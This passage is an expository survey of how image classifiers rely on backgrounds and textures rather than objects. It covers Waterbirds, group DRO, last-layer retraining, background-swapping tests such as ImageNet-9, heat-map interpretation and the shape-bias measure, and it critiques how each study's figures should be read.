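Preventing memorisation does not fix this on its own. Sagawa and colleagues also trained with a penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger than usual, which kept the network from fitting every training image. Worst-group accuracy on the test set fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. When the network can't fit every image, misclassifying the 56 waterbirds on land adds very little to the average loss over 4,795 images.

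### Whether the network has learned the bird

A network that labels a gull "landbird" because of the trees behind it may be unable to recognise gulls. Or it may have enough information about the gull but give too much weight to the trees. The last layer only computes a weighted sum of 2,048 features, so either problem could cause the same wrong answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested their networks on the same birds against plain grey. The network that scored 73.8% on its worst group with ordinary backgrounds scored 93.7% on grey ones. A network trained without a single exception to the usual pairing of bird and background rose from 38.4% to 94%. The networks that had relied on the background could tell the birds apart almost as well as a network trained only on birds against grey, which scored 95.5%.

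They also found that a network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the formula for the dumbbell and the arm. If a gull contributes 2 to the "waterbird" score and a forest contributes −3, the total is −1 and the network classifies the picture as "landbird", even though it scores the gull correctly.

In the same experiment, the network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds scored just 75.2% on its worst group when tested with ordinary ones, about the same as the network trained on the biased data. The grey images couldn't have taught it to link water with waterbirds. It probably made errors because it had never had to find a bird among trees or waves, so a low worst-group accuracy doesn't always mean that a network has learned the wrong association.

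If the last layer's weights are the problem, changing them should fix it. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the lower layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of images in which the four groups were equally common. This amounts to fitting a logistic regression to the 2,048 features. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Even when the lower layers had been trained without any exceptions, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%.

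When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained all the layers from scratch on the balanced images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. The useful features must therefore have come from earlier training, which included ImageNet as well as the biased Waterbirds images. A network trained only on ImageNet before its last layer was replaced scored 88.7%. Without ImageNet, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to 53.9%, a large gain that still left a poor classifier. So on Waterbirds, the bird features come mostly from ImageNet, and the experiment mainly shows that training on the biased data doesn't destroy them.

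Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the poor result without ImageNet to having only 4,795 images, too few to learn good features from scratch. Their results on CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities' faces, support this. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the misleading cue because few of the blond people are men. Without earlier training on ImageNet, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

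They also trained small networks from random weights on stacked images like Shah and colleagues', with an easy digit on top and the real object below. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the object almost as well as a network trained on the object alone. Shah and colleagues had tested only a perfect match, so a few exceptions seem to greatly change what a network represents.

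When the two halves matched perfectly in training, the results depended on how hard the bottom object was to recognize. Kirichenko and colleagues compared each network with one trained on the top digits alone, whose features could be useful for the bottom half only by luck. When the bottom half was also a digit, the network trained on both halves did better, scoring 99% against 92%. When the bottom half was a car or a truck, it did no better than the network trained on top digits alone, which scored 61.4%, so there is no sign that it had learned anything about cars or trucks.

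The method also needs images in which the cue doesn't predict the label, and someone has to know what the cue is to collect them. Li and colleagues tested a version that balances the labels but not the backgrounds. Trained from random weights, it scored 31.6% on the worst group in Waterbirds, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training and 79.4% for a diffusion model used as a classifier.

### Reweighting the groups

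If a classifier learns to rely on the background because the loss averages over so many images where the background matches the bird, then weighting the same images differently should change what it learns. The simplest way to do this is to draw training images from each group equally often. Half of the water pictures then contain landbirds, so from the start training doesn't push the classifier towards using the background.

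Sagawa and colleagues compared this with a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\left[L(\theta;x,y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $g$ for one of the four groups. During training, the program keeps a separate weight for each group and increases it when that group's loss is high. With settings tuned for each method, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for equal sampling and 91.4% for group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% with ordinary training to 95.1% with equal sampling and 93.5% with group DRO.

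Group DRO was much less effective when the network could memorise. Once the network fits every training image, the loss is close to zero in every group, and multiplying it by a large weight leaves it close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues tested both kinds of loss with both strengths of the penalty on large weights, which gave these worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

| | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
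|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |

This is good evidence for the two-part explanation. The strong penalty lowers worst-group accuracy under the average loss, because the network stops fitting the exceptions, and raises it under the worst-group loss, because the network has to learn something that works for all four groups. A further correction gives small groups extra importance because networks overfit them more, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

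Group DRO requires a group label for every training image, so someone has to suspect that the background matters and label it. The labels don't have to be perfect. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

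### Replacing the backgrounds

A more direct test is to change the pictures so that the background no longer predicts the label. Image generators can do this without new photographs by inpainting, which redraws a chosen region and leaves the rest unchanged.

Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, used one program to find the bird and another to trace its outline. A diffusion model called FLUX.1-Fill then redrew everything outside the outline from prompts such as "lake", "mountain" or "forest", giving four new versions of each training image. Before learning any labels, the network trained on pairs of pictures of the same bird against different backgrounds, with a loss that rewards similar features within each pair. They then trained it to classify, weighting all groups equally for a short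 period before using group DRO.

The full method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training. But group DRO, which is part of the method, scored 91.6% by itself in the same table, and retraining the last layer scored 92.3%. Without the training on pairs, the generated images and group DRO together scored 89.6%, less than group DRO alone. These results give little reason to think that the new backgrounds added anything to the reweighting. The results are more encouraging on MetaShift, a set of photos of cats and dogs among different household objects, where the full method scored 81.7%, compared with 67.1% for group DRO and 78.3% for the best of the other methods.

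Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, instead keep the background and replace the bird. From a sample of the training pictures, they find a new "word" that makes Stable Diffusion draw a typical landbird, and use it to paint a landbird over the waterbird in a picture of a lake. They don't need group labels on the training images because they assume that bird and background match in the images on which an ordinary classifier has the lowest loss, and they alter those images.

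Some of the new images fail because the old bird remains or a shapeless patch appears where the new one should be. The method keeps an image only if the original classifier's probability for the old label has dropped and a measure of which pixels caused the change points to the repainted area. This check works only if the classifier already responds to birds to some extent. If the classifier relied only on the water, its answer would stay the same even after a perfect replacement, and the method would discard the image. In Yadav and colleagues' comparison, the method scored 88.4% on the worst group in Waterbirds.

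Chen and colleagues move objects to other pictures without using a generator. They cut out a region containing the object and place it over a different training image, and they also reduce the influence of parts of the feature map that seem to belong to the background. They tested this on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Accuracy on the rarest classes rose from 9.1% to 23.9%, while accuracy on the most common classes barely changed, from 65.2% to 65.5%. This is what you'd expect if the classifier relies most on backgrounds for rare classes, but rare classes also have the most to gain from any method that makes extra training images.

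Generating a whole picture from a prompt is harder than repainting part of one, because the generator may have the same association as the classifier. *ASPIRE* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of dog sleds. Most of ImageNet's photographs of dog sleds also show a dog, and classifiers trained on them fail to recognise a sled without one. Generated pictures of sleds without dogs could correct this, but Stable Diffusion usually includes the dogs when asked for a dog sled. It often includes them even when asked for "a dog sled without a dog", because image generators are poor at following negations.

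Ghosh and colleagues get around this by starting from real photographs. A captioning model describes each picture, and GPT-4 identifies the objects and the background from the caption. An editing program then removes the objects one at a time or changes the background. If the classifier gets the edited picture wrong, the method treats the removed object or background as a possible shortcut. Stable Diffusion then learns a new meaning for the class name from the edited pictures and can generate more sleds without dogs. Ghosh and colleagues report that adding the generated images to the training set improved the worst-group accuracy of existing methods by between 1% and 38% across four data sets.

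## Tests that separate an object from its background

Background dependence is the degree to which a model's output changes when the background changes and the object does not. Measuring it requires pairs of images that differ only in the background, but ordinary photography almost never produces such pairs. Researchers have approximated them by testing classifiers on photos from new places, pasting cut-out objects onto other scenes, and having an image generator redraw the surroundings. Some have shown a classifier only a small piece of background. Each method also changes something besides the background, which affects how to interpret its results.

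### The same animals in new places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, use cows to illustrate the problem. A commercial recognition service labelled cows correctly on an alpine pasture but missed or mislabelled them on a beach. A few examples can't show how common such errors are, so Beery and colleagues assembled a data set from twenty camera traps, the fixed cameras that biologists leave outdoors to photograph passing animals.

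A camera trap doesn't move, so all its pictures have nearly the same background. If one camera photographs mostly coyotes, a classifier can get most of its pictures right by recognising the background. Testing it on more pictures from that camera won't reveal this. Beery, Van Horn and Perona therefore trained systems on a handful of locations and tested them on others, changing the place while keeping the method of photography roughly constant. Systems that only had to find the animal generalised poorly to the new locations, and systems that had to name it did even worse.

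However, a new location changes more than the background. *WildIng* (2026), which still uses this data set, lists poor light at night, motion blur, vegetation in front of the animal, and animals so close to the camera that perspective distorts them. If one camera is closer to the trail than another, accuracy may fall for reasons unrelated to the background.

Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes falls catastrophically when a classifier is used in a new region. They attribute the drop to both changed backgrounds and species missing from the training data. A classifier can't name a species it has no label for, whatever the background. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) deliberately combines new regions with new species, which makes it a realistic test for ecologists but a poor measure of background dependence.

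### Cutting objects out and pasting them elsewhere

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, changed the background directly. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle", with 450 test images in each, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. They then built several versions of a data set called ImageNet-9. Some versions contain only the background, while others paste the object onto the background of a different photograph, either from the same class or from a class chosen at random.

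They tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's original 1,000 classes and another trained on the nine broad ones. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

| Test images | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

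The two networks lose 19.9 and 20.7 points between the original photographs and the images with random backgrounds. The first network loses 13.9 of its points when an object moves to another background from its own class, which should still suggest the right label. Rough edges, mismatched lighting and badly cut objects probably explain much of this loss. Xiao and colleagues therefore define the background gap as the difference between the last two rows, since both kinds of image were cut and pasted in the same way. The gap is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second, so the second seems to depend more on the background, although the total losses are similar.

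Across all the architectures Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap was about 6 to 14 points for networks trained on the 1,000 classes and 13 to 22 for networks trained on nine. They looked for the reason for this difference but leave the question open. They tested whether narrower classes, such as 116 kinds of dog, force a network to rely on the object. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images made no noticeable difference.

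They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier answer with the background's class. This figure measures how often the search succeeded, not how often such errors occur. If each background independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of overriding a given object, trying 2,000 backgrounds would succeed for about 86% of objects. Some backgrounds override objects far more often than that. One from an insect photograph made the classifier label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

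The same paper reports that classifiers needed the background to label about 35% of the test images correctly. These are images that a classifier labelled correctly in the original photograph but incorrectly when the object was pasted onto a random background. Unlike the background gap, this figure includes errors caused by cutting and pasting, so 35% is probably too high.

ImageNet-9 treats a background as either right or wrong for an object. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measure how wrong it is. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights $u_i$ for each class $i$, and classes that look alike tend to have similar weights. The distance between two classes is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists:

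$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

Bersch and colleagues averaged this distance over ten classifiers. They then removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and pasted in objects from other classes at every distance. Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models they tested, including CLIP, and was 9 to 19 points lower for the most dissimilar pairs than for the most similar. The decline remained when they controlled statistically for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, for how abrupt the pasted edge was.

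Because classifiers define the distance, it could partly measure which classes they already tend to confuse. Distances from networks with a different kind of pretraining gave the same decline in accuracy, but distances based on a dictionary of word meanings did not. "Far" here means far apart in appearance, as measured by image classifiers. For some backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural scenes, accuracy instead rose as the mismatch grew, and Bersch and colleagues don't know why.

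### Backgrounds from a generator

An image generator can draw a new scene around an object, which avoids most of the seams and mismatched lighting that come from pasting it onto another background. In *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024), one program outlines the object and another captions the photograph. A version of Stable Diffusion trained for inpainting then redraws everything outside the outline from a prompt. The prompt is meant to control the background without changing the object.

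They started with about 30,000 ImageNet photographs that a group of seven classifiers usually labelled correctly. They discarded pictures in which it is hard to say where the object ends, as with a mountain tent, and pictures with poor outlines. The remaining 5,505 images, from 582 classes, form the data set ImageNet-B. On 1,000 of them, the average accuracy of the same seven classifiers was as follows:

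| Background | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% |
| From a prompt naming the class | 94.7% |
| From a caption of the original | 91.1% |
| Coloured (worst prompt) | 83.4% |
| Textured (worst prompt) | 81.6% |
| Optimised to fool a ResNet-50 | 21.7% |

For the last row, a program repeatedly adjusted the generator's inputs to make a ResNet-50 give the wrong answer. That network's accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the other six scored between 14.0% and 32.1%.

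Since Malik and colleagues selected photographs that these classifiers already got right, almost any change could only lower the scores. The prompt that names the class lowered them by about 3 points, which roughly estimates the effect of the redrawing itself. Textured backgrounds lowered them by another 13 points, but these backgrounds both remove the usual context and add clutter around the object, which may make it harder to find. The Waterbirds network trained on grey backgrounds had a similar difficulty with ordinary scenes.

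A generator meant to change only the background can also alter the object. LANCE, an earlier editing method, lowered the classifiers' average accuracy to 85.4%. When Malik and colleagues covered the backgrounds in both the original and the LANCE-edited images, accuracy still dropped sharply on the edited ones. LANCE must therefore have changed the objects themselves, so the lower accuracy can't be attributed to the backgrounds alone. The same check is easy to run on any edits that are claimed to change only the background.

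The figures give little support for the paper's further conclusion that object detectors, which draw a box around each object, are less affected by new backgrounds than classifiers are. The detector's average precision fell from 58.0 to 45.8 on textured backgrounds. This was a larger proportional drop than the classifiers' drop in accuracy, although the two tests used different photographs.

### Patches too small to show the object

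A much simpler way to remove the object is to keep only a corner of the picture. In *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, Erukude (2024) cut a 20-by-20-pixel square from the top left of every image in six data sets and trained a network on the squares. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the network scored 17%, compared with 10% for guessing. On COIL-20, which contains photographs of twenty objects on a turntable, it scored 27.8%, compared with 5% for guessing.

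The network learned from the squares, so these results show that the corners contain information about the labels, but not that a network trained on whole pictures would use it. On ImageNet-9, for example, networks trained only on backgrounds reached 40% to 50% accuracy, while the ResNet-50 trained on whole images from 1,000 classes reached 17.8% when tested on backgrounds alone.

Erukude cut pictures without a usable background into tiles and shuffled the tiles. A network trained on the ten ImageNet classes in 16-pixel tiles reached 28.4% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from the object itself, since a 16-pixel tile can still show fur or part of a wheel, though Erukude treats the result as a sign of bias. Shuffling every pixel separately left only the picture's overall mix of colours, and accuracy on these classes fell to the 10% expected from guessing.

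In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing which parts of an image a classifier uses. They trained four kinds of network on whole images from eight plant data sets, then tested them without retraining on 20-pixel patches from the four corners and the centre.

| Data set | Equal chance for each class | Whole images | Patches |
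|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 50.0% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepWeeds | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% |
| OpenSprayer | 50.0% | 93.4% | 70.2% |
| Cassava | 20.0% | 71.3% | 33.6% |
| Sugarcane | 9.1% | 77.5% | 16.9% |
| PlantVillage | 6.7% | 87.5% | 12.9% |
| Oxford 102 | 1.0% | 86.2% | 1.7% |
| PlantDoc | 3.7% | 44.0% | 3.7% |

Dalal and colleagues count the first six data sets as above chance, but they define chance as one divided by the number of classes, which is the right comparison only if the classes are equally common. On DeepWeeds, accuracy within each class, averaged over the nine classes, was only about 11%. A network that gave every patch the same label would score one ninth, or about 11%, on this measure, and its ordinary accuracy would still be 52% if that label fit 52% of the images.

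When Dalal and colleagues tested on equal numbers from each class, the DeepWeeds result fell to about chance. Two of the four networks also fell to chance on WeedCrop, while the other two stayed above it. Results on Cassava also varied by network. All four networks stayed clearly above chance only on OpenSprayer. Even there, a patch from a field photograph may contain part of the plant, especially if it comes from the centre.

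A low score on patches doesn't show that a network ignores the background, either. The program enlarges each patch more than tenfold to fit the network's input, which produces a blur unlike anything in the training set. A network might also rely on a whole meadow but fail to recognise one corner of it.

### Silhouettes and edges

Covering an object in an image can still leave clues to its identity. Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, which studies re-identification, the task of identifying the individual animal in a photograph. Their data set has photographs of 31 jaguars from the Brazilian Pantanal, each with its own pattern of rosettes. Blacking out the jaguar to test the background leaves a silhouette that still shows the animal's pose and how the photographer framed it.

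The problem is worse when the task is to name the kind of object, since a bird's outline is nearly enough to label it "bird". One version of ImageNet-9 has this flaw because it blacks out the object along its outline. Another blacks out a rectangle around the object, which still reveals the object's size and proportions. For the background-only results in the table above, Xiao and colleagues filled the rectangle with repeated strips of the surrounding scene.

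They avoided filling the hole with a neural network. An inpainting model that had learned that insects sit on flowers might paint one into the gap, restoring the evidence the test was supposed to remove. Bersch and colleagues used inpainting, but found that automatic filling often left duplicated textures or remains of the object. They had a person choose the region to remove, repeat the process where necessary and inspect every result.

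Inpainting is less risky with the jaguars. A generator may know that a riverbank suggests a jaguar, but it doesn't know which one. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues filled the holes with FLUX.1-Fill and compared how well each recognition method worked on the background alone and on the jaguar alone:

$$\text{BG/FG} = \frac{\text{mAP(inpainted background)}}{\text{mAP(jaguar alone)}}$$

For each photograph, the method ranks all the others by similarity. Mean average precision (mAP) is high when other photographs of the same jaguar rank near the top. Each jaguar counts equally toward mAP, however many photographs it has.

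Across 16 methods with no extra training on jaguars, the ratio ranged from 0.52 to 1.17. Four methods had a ratio of 1.00 or more, meaning they identified individual jaguars at least as well from the background as from the coat. MiewID-MSv2, a network trained on wildlife, had the lowest ratio, while a network with the same architecture trained on general photographs had a ratio of 1.03. Overall accuracy would not have been a reliable way to detect the problem, since the second most accurate method on whole photographs had a ratio of 0.77.

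A high ratio can also mean that a method is bad at recognizing jaguars by their coats. The four methods with ratios of 1.00 or above were all in the bottom half for accuracy on whole photographs. A method that ignored backgrounds completely would still have a ratio above zero, because even a random ranking puts some matches near the top. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues tested the jaguar and the background separately, so the ratio doesn't show which one determines the match when a jaguar appears against a background associated with another jaguar.

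The unnatural border around a pasted object can distort results in either direction. It may cause errors that look like background dependence, or it may make the object easier to find and hide the dependence. Comparing two sets of pasted images, as the background gap does, removes most of this effect if the edges are about equally bad in both.

### Where a network looks and what it relies on

Many heat maps leave the photograph unchanged, so they seem to avoid these difficulties. A common kind colours each pixel by how fast the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly, but a slight change can affect the score very differently from replacing a whole region.

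Suppose a classifier's "wolf" score rises with the amount of snow, $w$, until $w = 1$, so that snow contributes $\min(w, 1)$. In a picture with $w = 3$, a little more or less snow makes no difference, so the heat map is dark over the snow. Yet replacing all the snow with grass would lower the score by a full point. A region can also be bright on the map without deciding the label, like the arm in the dumbbell example.

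Erukude describes a study of networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Their heat maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including printed text, which is a good reason to suspect that the networks relied on those areas. Removing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would test whether they relied on the text.

The best-known heat map of a background comes from a classifier that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained to tell huskies from wolves in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow around it and no husky did. They made the classifier bad on purpose to test whether an explanation would help people notice the flaw. Their method, LIME, hides different combinations of regions in a picture, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a simple formula that gives each region a weight. For a husky misclassified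 as a wolf, LIME gave the most weight to regions of snow.

Ten of 27 graduate students said they trusted the classifier before seeing any explanations, and only 3 did afterwards. The experiment is good evidence about how people judge classifiers, but it doesn't show that networks trained on ordinary photographs confuse huskies with wolves because of snow. LIME's map is better evidence than a map based on slight changes to the picture, because LIME hides parts of the picture, although a photograph with blank regions is an unusual input.

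Vision transformers are harder to test because their image patches exchange information at every layer. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that large transformers use some patches in plain background areas to store information about the whole image. These patches keep less information about their own pixels, yet a simple classifier can identify the image better from one of them than from an ordinary patch. If a map shows the network relying on a patch of empty sky, the network may therefore be using information it stored there about a dog elsewhere in the image. When the researchers added a few extra slots for this information, called registers, the network stopped using background patches this way.

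Conversely, a network can find the object without using that information to classify the image. Bersch and colleagues decoded a class from each patch of a vision transformer. In some misclassified images, many patches gave the correct class. That class was among the network's top five answers for 98.7% of these images.

Bersch and colleagues then wrote a rule that switches to the second choice when its score is close to the first choice's and the patches supporting it are close together. The rule corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct answers wrong. They tuned it on the same images and don't claim that it reveals the cause of the errors. Still, the finding resembles the behavior of the Waterbirds networks that scored a gull correctly but gave the forest more weight.

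### When using the background is a fault

People use backgrounds too. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research on human vision and accept that context may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted. They think classifiers rely on it more than people do on ImageNet, where a person can recognise most of the objects without the background. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't come from testing people on the swapped pictures.

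Probability theory gives a standard for how much weight the background deserves. Let $o$ be the bird's appearance and $b$ the background in Waterbirds, and suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common. If, within each kind of bird, appearance has nothing to do with the background, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{water}\mid o,b)}{P(\text{land}\mid o,b)} = \log\frac{P(o\mid\text{water})}{P(o\mid\text{land})} + \log\frac{P(b\mid\text{water})}{P(b\mid\text{land})}$$

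When 95% of birds are on the matching background, a forest adds log(0.05/0.95), or about −2.9, to the log-odds of "waterbird". If an unclear view of a gull adds 2, the total is −0.9, and the probability of "waterbird" is 28%. "Landbird" is then the best guess on the training distribution, where 72% of birds that look like this in a forest are landbirds, although it is wrong for this gull. A clear view that added 6 would give a probability of about 96% despite the trees. The background therefore changes the answer of a classifier that weighs the evidence correctly mainly when the object is unclear.

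On this account, backgrounds should mislead a network less as it gets better at recognizing objects, even if it also gets better at recognizing backgrounds. Results on ImageNet-9 give this some support. Among the five networks trained on 1,000 classes, the least accurate on ImageNet (67.9%) scored 15.7% on backgrounds alone and had a background gap of 13.6 points. The most accurate (80.0%) scored 20.6% on backgrounds alone but had a gap of 7.8 points. The pattern is loose, since the ResNet-50, which was in the middle for accuracy, had the smallest gap.

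Using the background is a fault when it overrides an object that is clear enough to identify on its own, or when the link between background and label is weaker in use than it was in training. If half of all waterbirds and half of all landbirds lived in forests, the forest should contribute nothing, but the classifier would still subtract 2.9 because the photograph contains no evidence that the link has changed.

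Training on objects with random backgrounds makes a classifier depend less on the background. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, it raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy on the original photographs. Someone sorting holiday pictures might reasonably prefer a classifier that uses the scenery, but a biologist checking whether a species has spread to a new habitat should not, because that classifier is most likely to be wrong about the first animals to arrive there.

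## Texture against shape in classifiers

Texture, unlike background, is part of the object. A classifier that recognised cougars only by their fur would therefore pass tests that paste the animal into a new scene, such as a beach, because its fur stays the same. A classifier can recognise texture from a small piece of the surface, without the animal's outline or the arrangement of its parts. To find out whether a classifier relies on texture or shape, researchers have to change one and keep the other.

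Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network.) They define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a crowd of bottles counts as a texture even though each bottle has a shape. They define shape as all the contours that describe an object's form, including those inside its silhouette.

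### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The researchers first removed the texture from images. Four ImageNet networks were much worse than people at recognising black silhouettes, and the gap was wider for drawings made only of edges. But networks often fail on any images that look unlike their training photographs, so the missing texture may not have been the cause. The researchers therefore made images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another.

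They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. Each of the 16 classes, such as cat, car and bottle, had ten photographs and three textures. An animal's texture was usually a close-up of its skin or fur, while a manufactured object's was often a picture of many such objects together. They used only pictures that all four networks classified correctly.

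A method called style transfer then combined the pictures in pairs. It uses a trained network to compare images. Let $F_{ik}$ be the response of feature $i$ at position $k$ in one layer of that network. A program adjusts the pixels of a new image until its responses resemble those of the cat photograph position by position, while its sums

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

resemble those of the elephant skin. Because each sum runs over all positions, $G$ records which features occur together but not where. The result is roughly a cat's contours filled and surrounded with elephant skin.

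The set had 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape class with a texture class. The analysis leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same class. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told the participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For one image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three predictions.

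Another group of people, told to ignore the textures, gave almost the same answers. A third group, told to ignore the shapes, still named the shape more often than the texture.

### What the shape bias leaves out

These percentages are called the shape bias. If $n_s$ answers name the shape and $n_t$ name the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture, so it ignores answers that match neither. If a network classifies 100 images and 40 answers match the shape, 20 match the texture and 40 match neither, its shape bias is 40/60, or 67%, although only 40% of its answers match the shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same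 shape bias, 80%, as one that names them in 80% and 20%.

Real networks with similar shape biases can differ in how often they identify the shape, and a higher shape bias can come mostly from identifying the texture less often. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports how often each network identified the shape and the texture, along with its shape bias. An AlexNet trained on labels had a shape bias of 29.8%, and one trained to give altered copies of the same photograph similar features had a shape bias of 29.9%, but the first identified the shape in 17.5% of images and the second in 12.6%. A ResNet-50 trained to detect how far a picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. The rotation-trained network identified the shape only slightly more often (14.2% against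 13.5%) but the texture much less often (29.8% against 48.2%).

The ratio also depends on which answers count. If a network's first choice is "rabbit", which isn't one of the 16 classes, a test restricted to those classes may record its second choice, "cat", instead. Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21% when all labels were allowed, compared with 20% and 30% under the restriction. These averages would give a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restriction.

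Some of the images are also hard to read. A keyboard covered in elephant skin may no longer look like a keyboard. When Kim and colleagues asked people to identify the cues, agreement among participants was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

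### Classifying from small patches

The networks could rely on texture only if it carried enough information about the labels. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) measured how well a classifier can perform without any view of the whole object. They replaced many of the 3-by-3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1-by-1 filters, so each feature in the last layer depends on a square of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side, within an image of 224 pixels a side.

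The resulting network, called a BagNet, computes a list of features $f(p)$ for each patch $p$. Its score for class $c$ is an average over the $N$ patches, where $w_c$ is the list of weights for that class:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p w_c \cdot f(p)$$

The network averages over patches, so it cannot use their arrangement. An image of five separate wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

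With 33-pixel patches, the correct label was among the network's five best guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet's test images. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% for 9-pixel patches, each covering less than 0.2% of the picture, and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

So a classifier can do well on ImageNet without learning any object's overall shape. But the patches contain more than texture. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets identified flamingos by their beaks, which are small shapes, and the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of something green, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

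To test whether ordinary networks use the whole object, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a method that keeps the sums $G$ but destroys the spatial arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. They also blanked out parts of unscrambled photographs, separately and together. When the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart, the effect on VGG-16 of blanking them together was close to the sum of their separate effects, as in a BagNet. The parts interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks, so VGG-16 is probably an extreme case.

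### Why ImageNet training favours texture

If a network can lower its training loss using texture alone, it should have to learn other cues once texture no longer predicts the class. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, creating a data set called Stylized-ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. The researchers used different style-transfer methods for the training and test images, so the network hadn't just adapted to artefacts in the test images.

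The repainting removed most of the local evidence. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored 10.0% top-five accuracy when trained and tested on the repainted images, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. Features learned from the repainted images also worked fairly well on normal photographs (82.6%), but a network trained on normal photographs scored 16.4% on the repainted ones.

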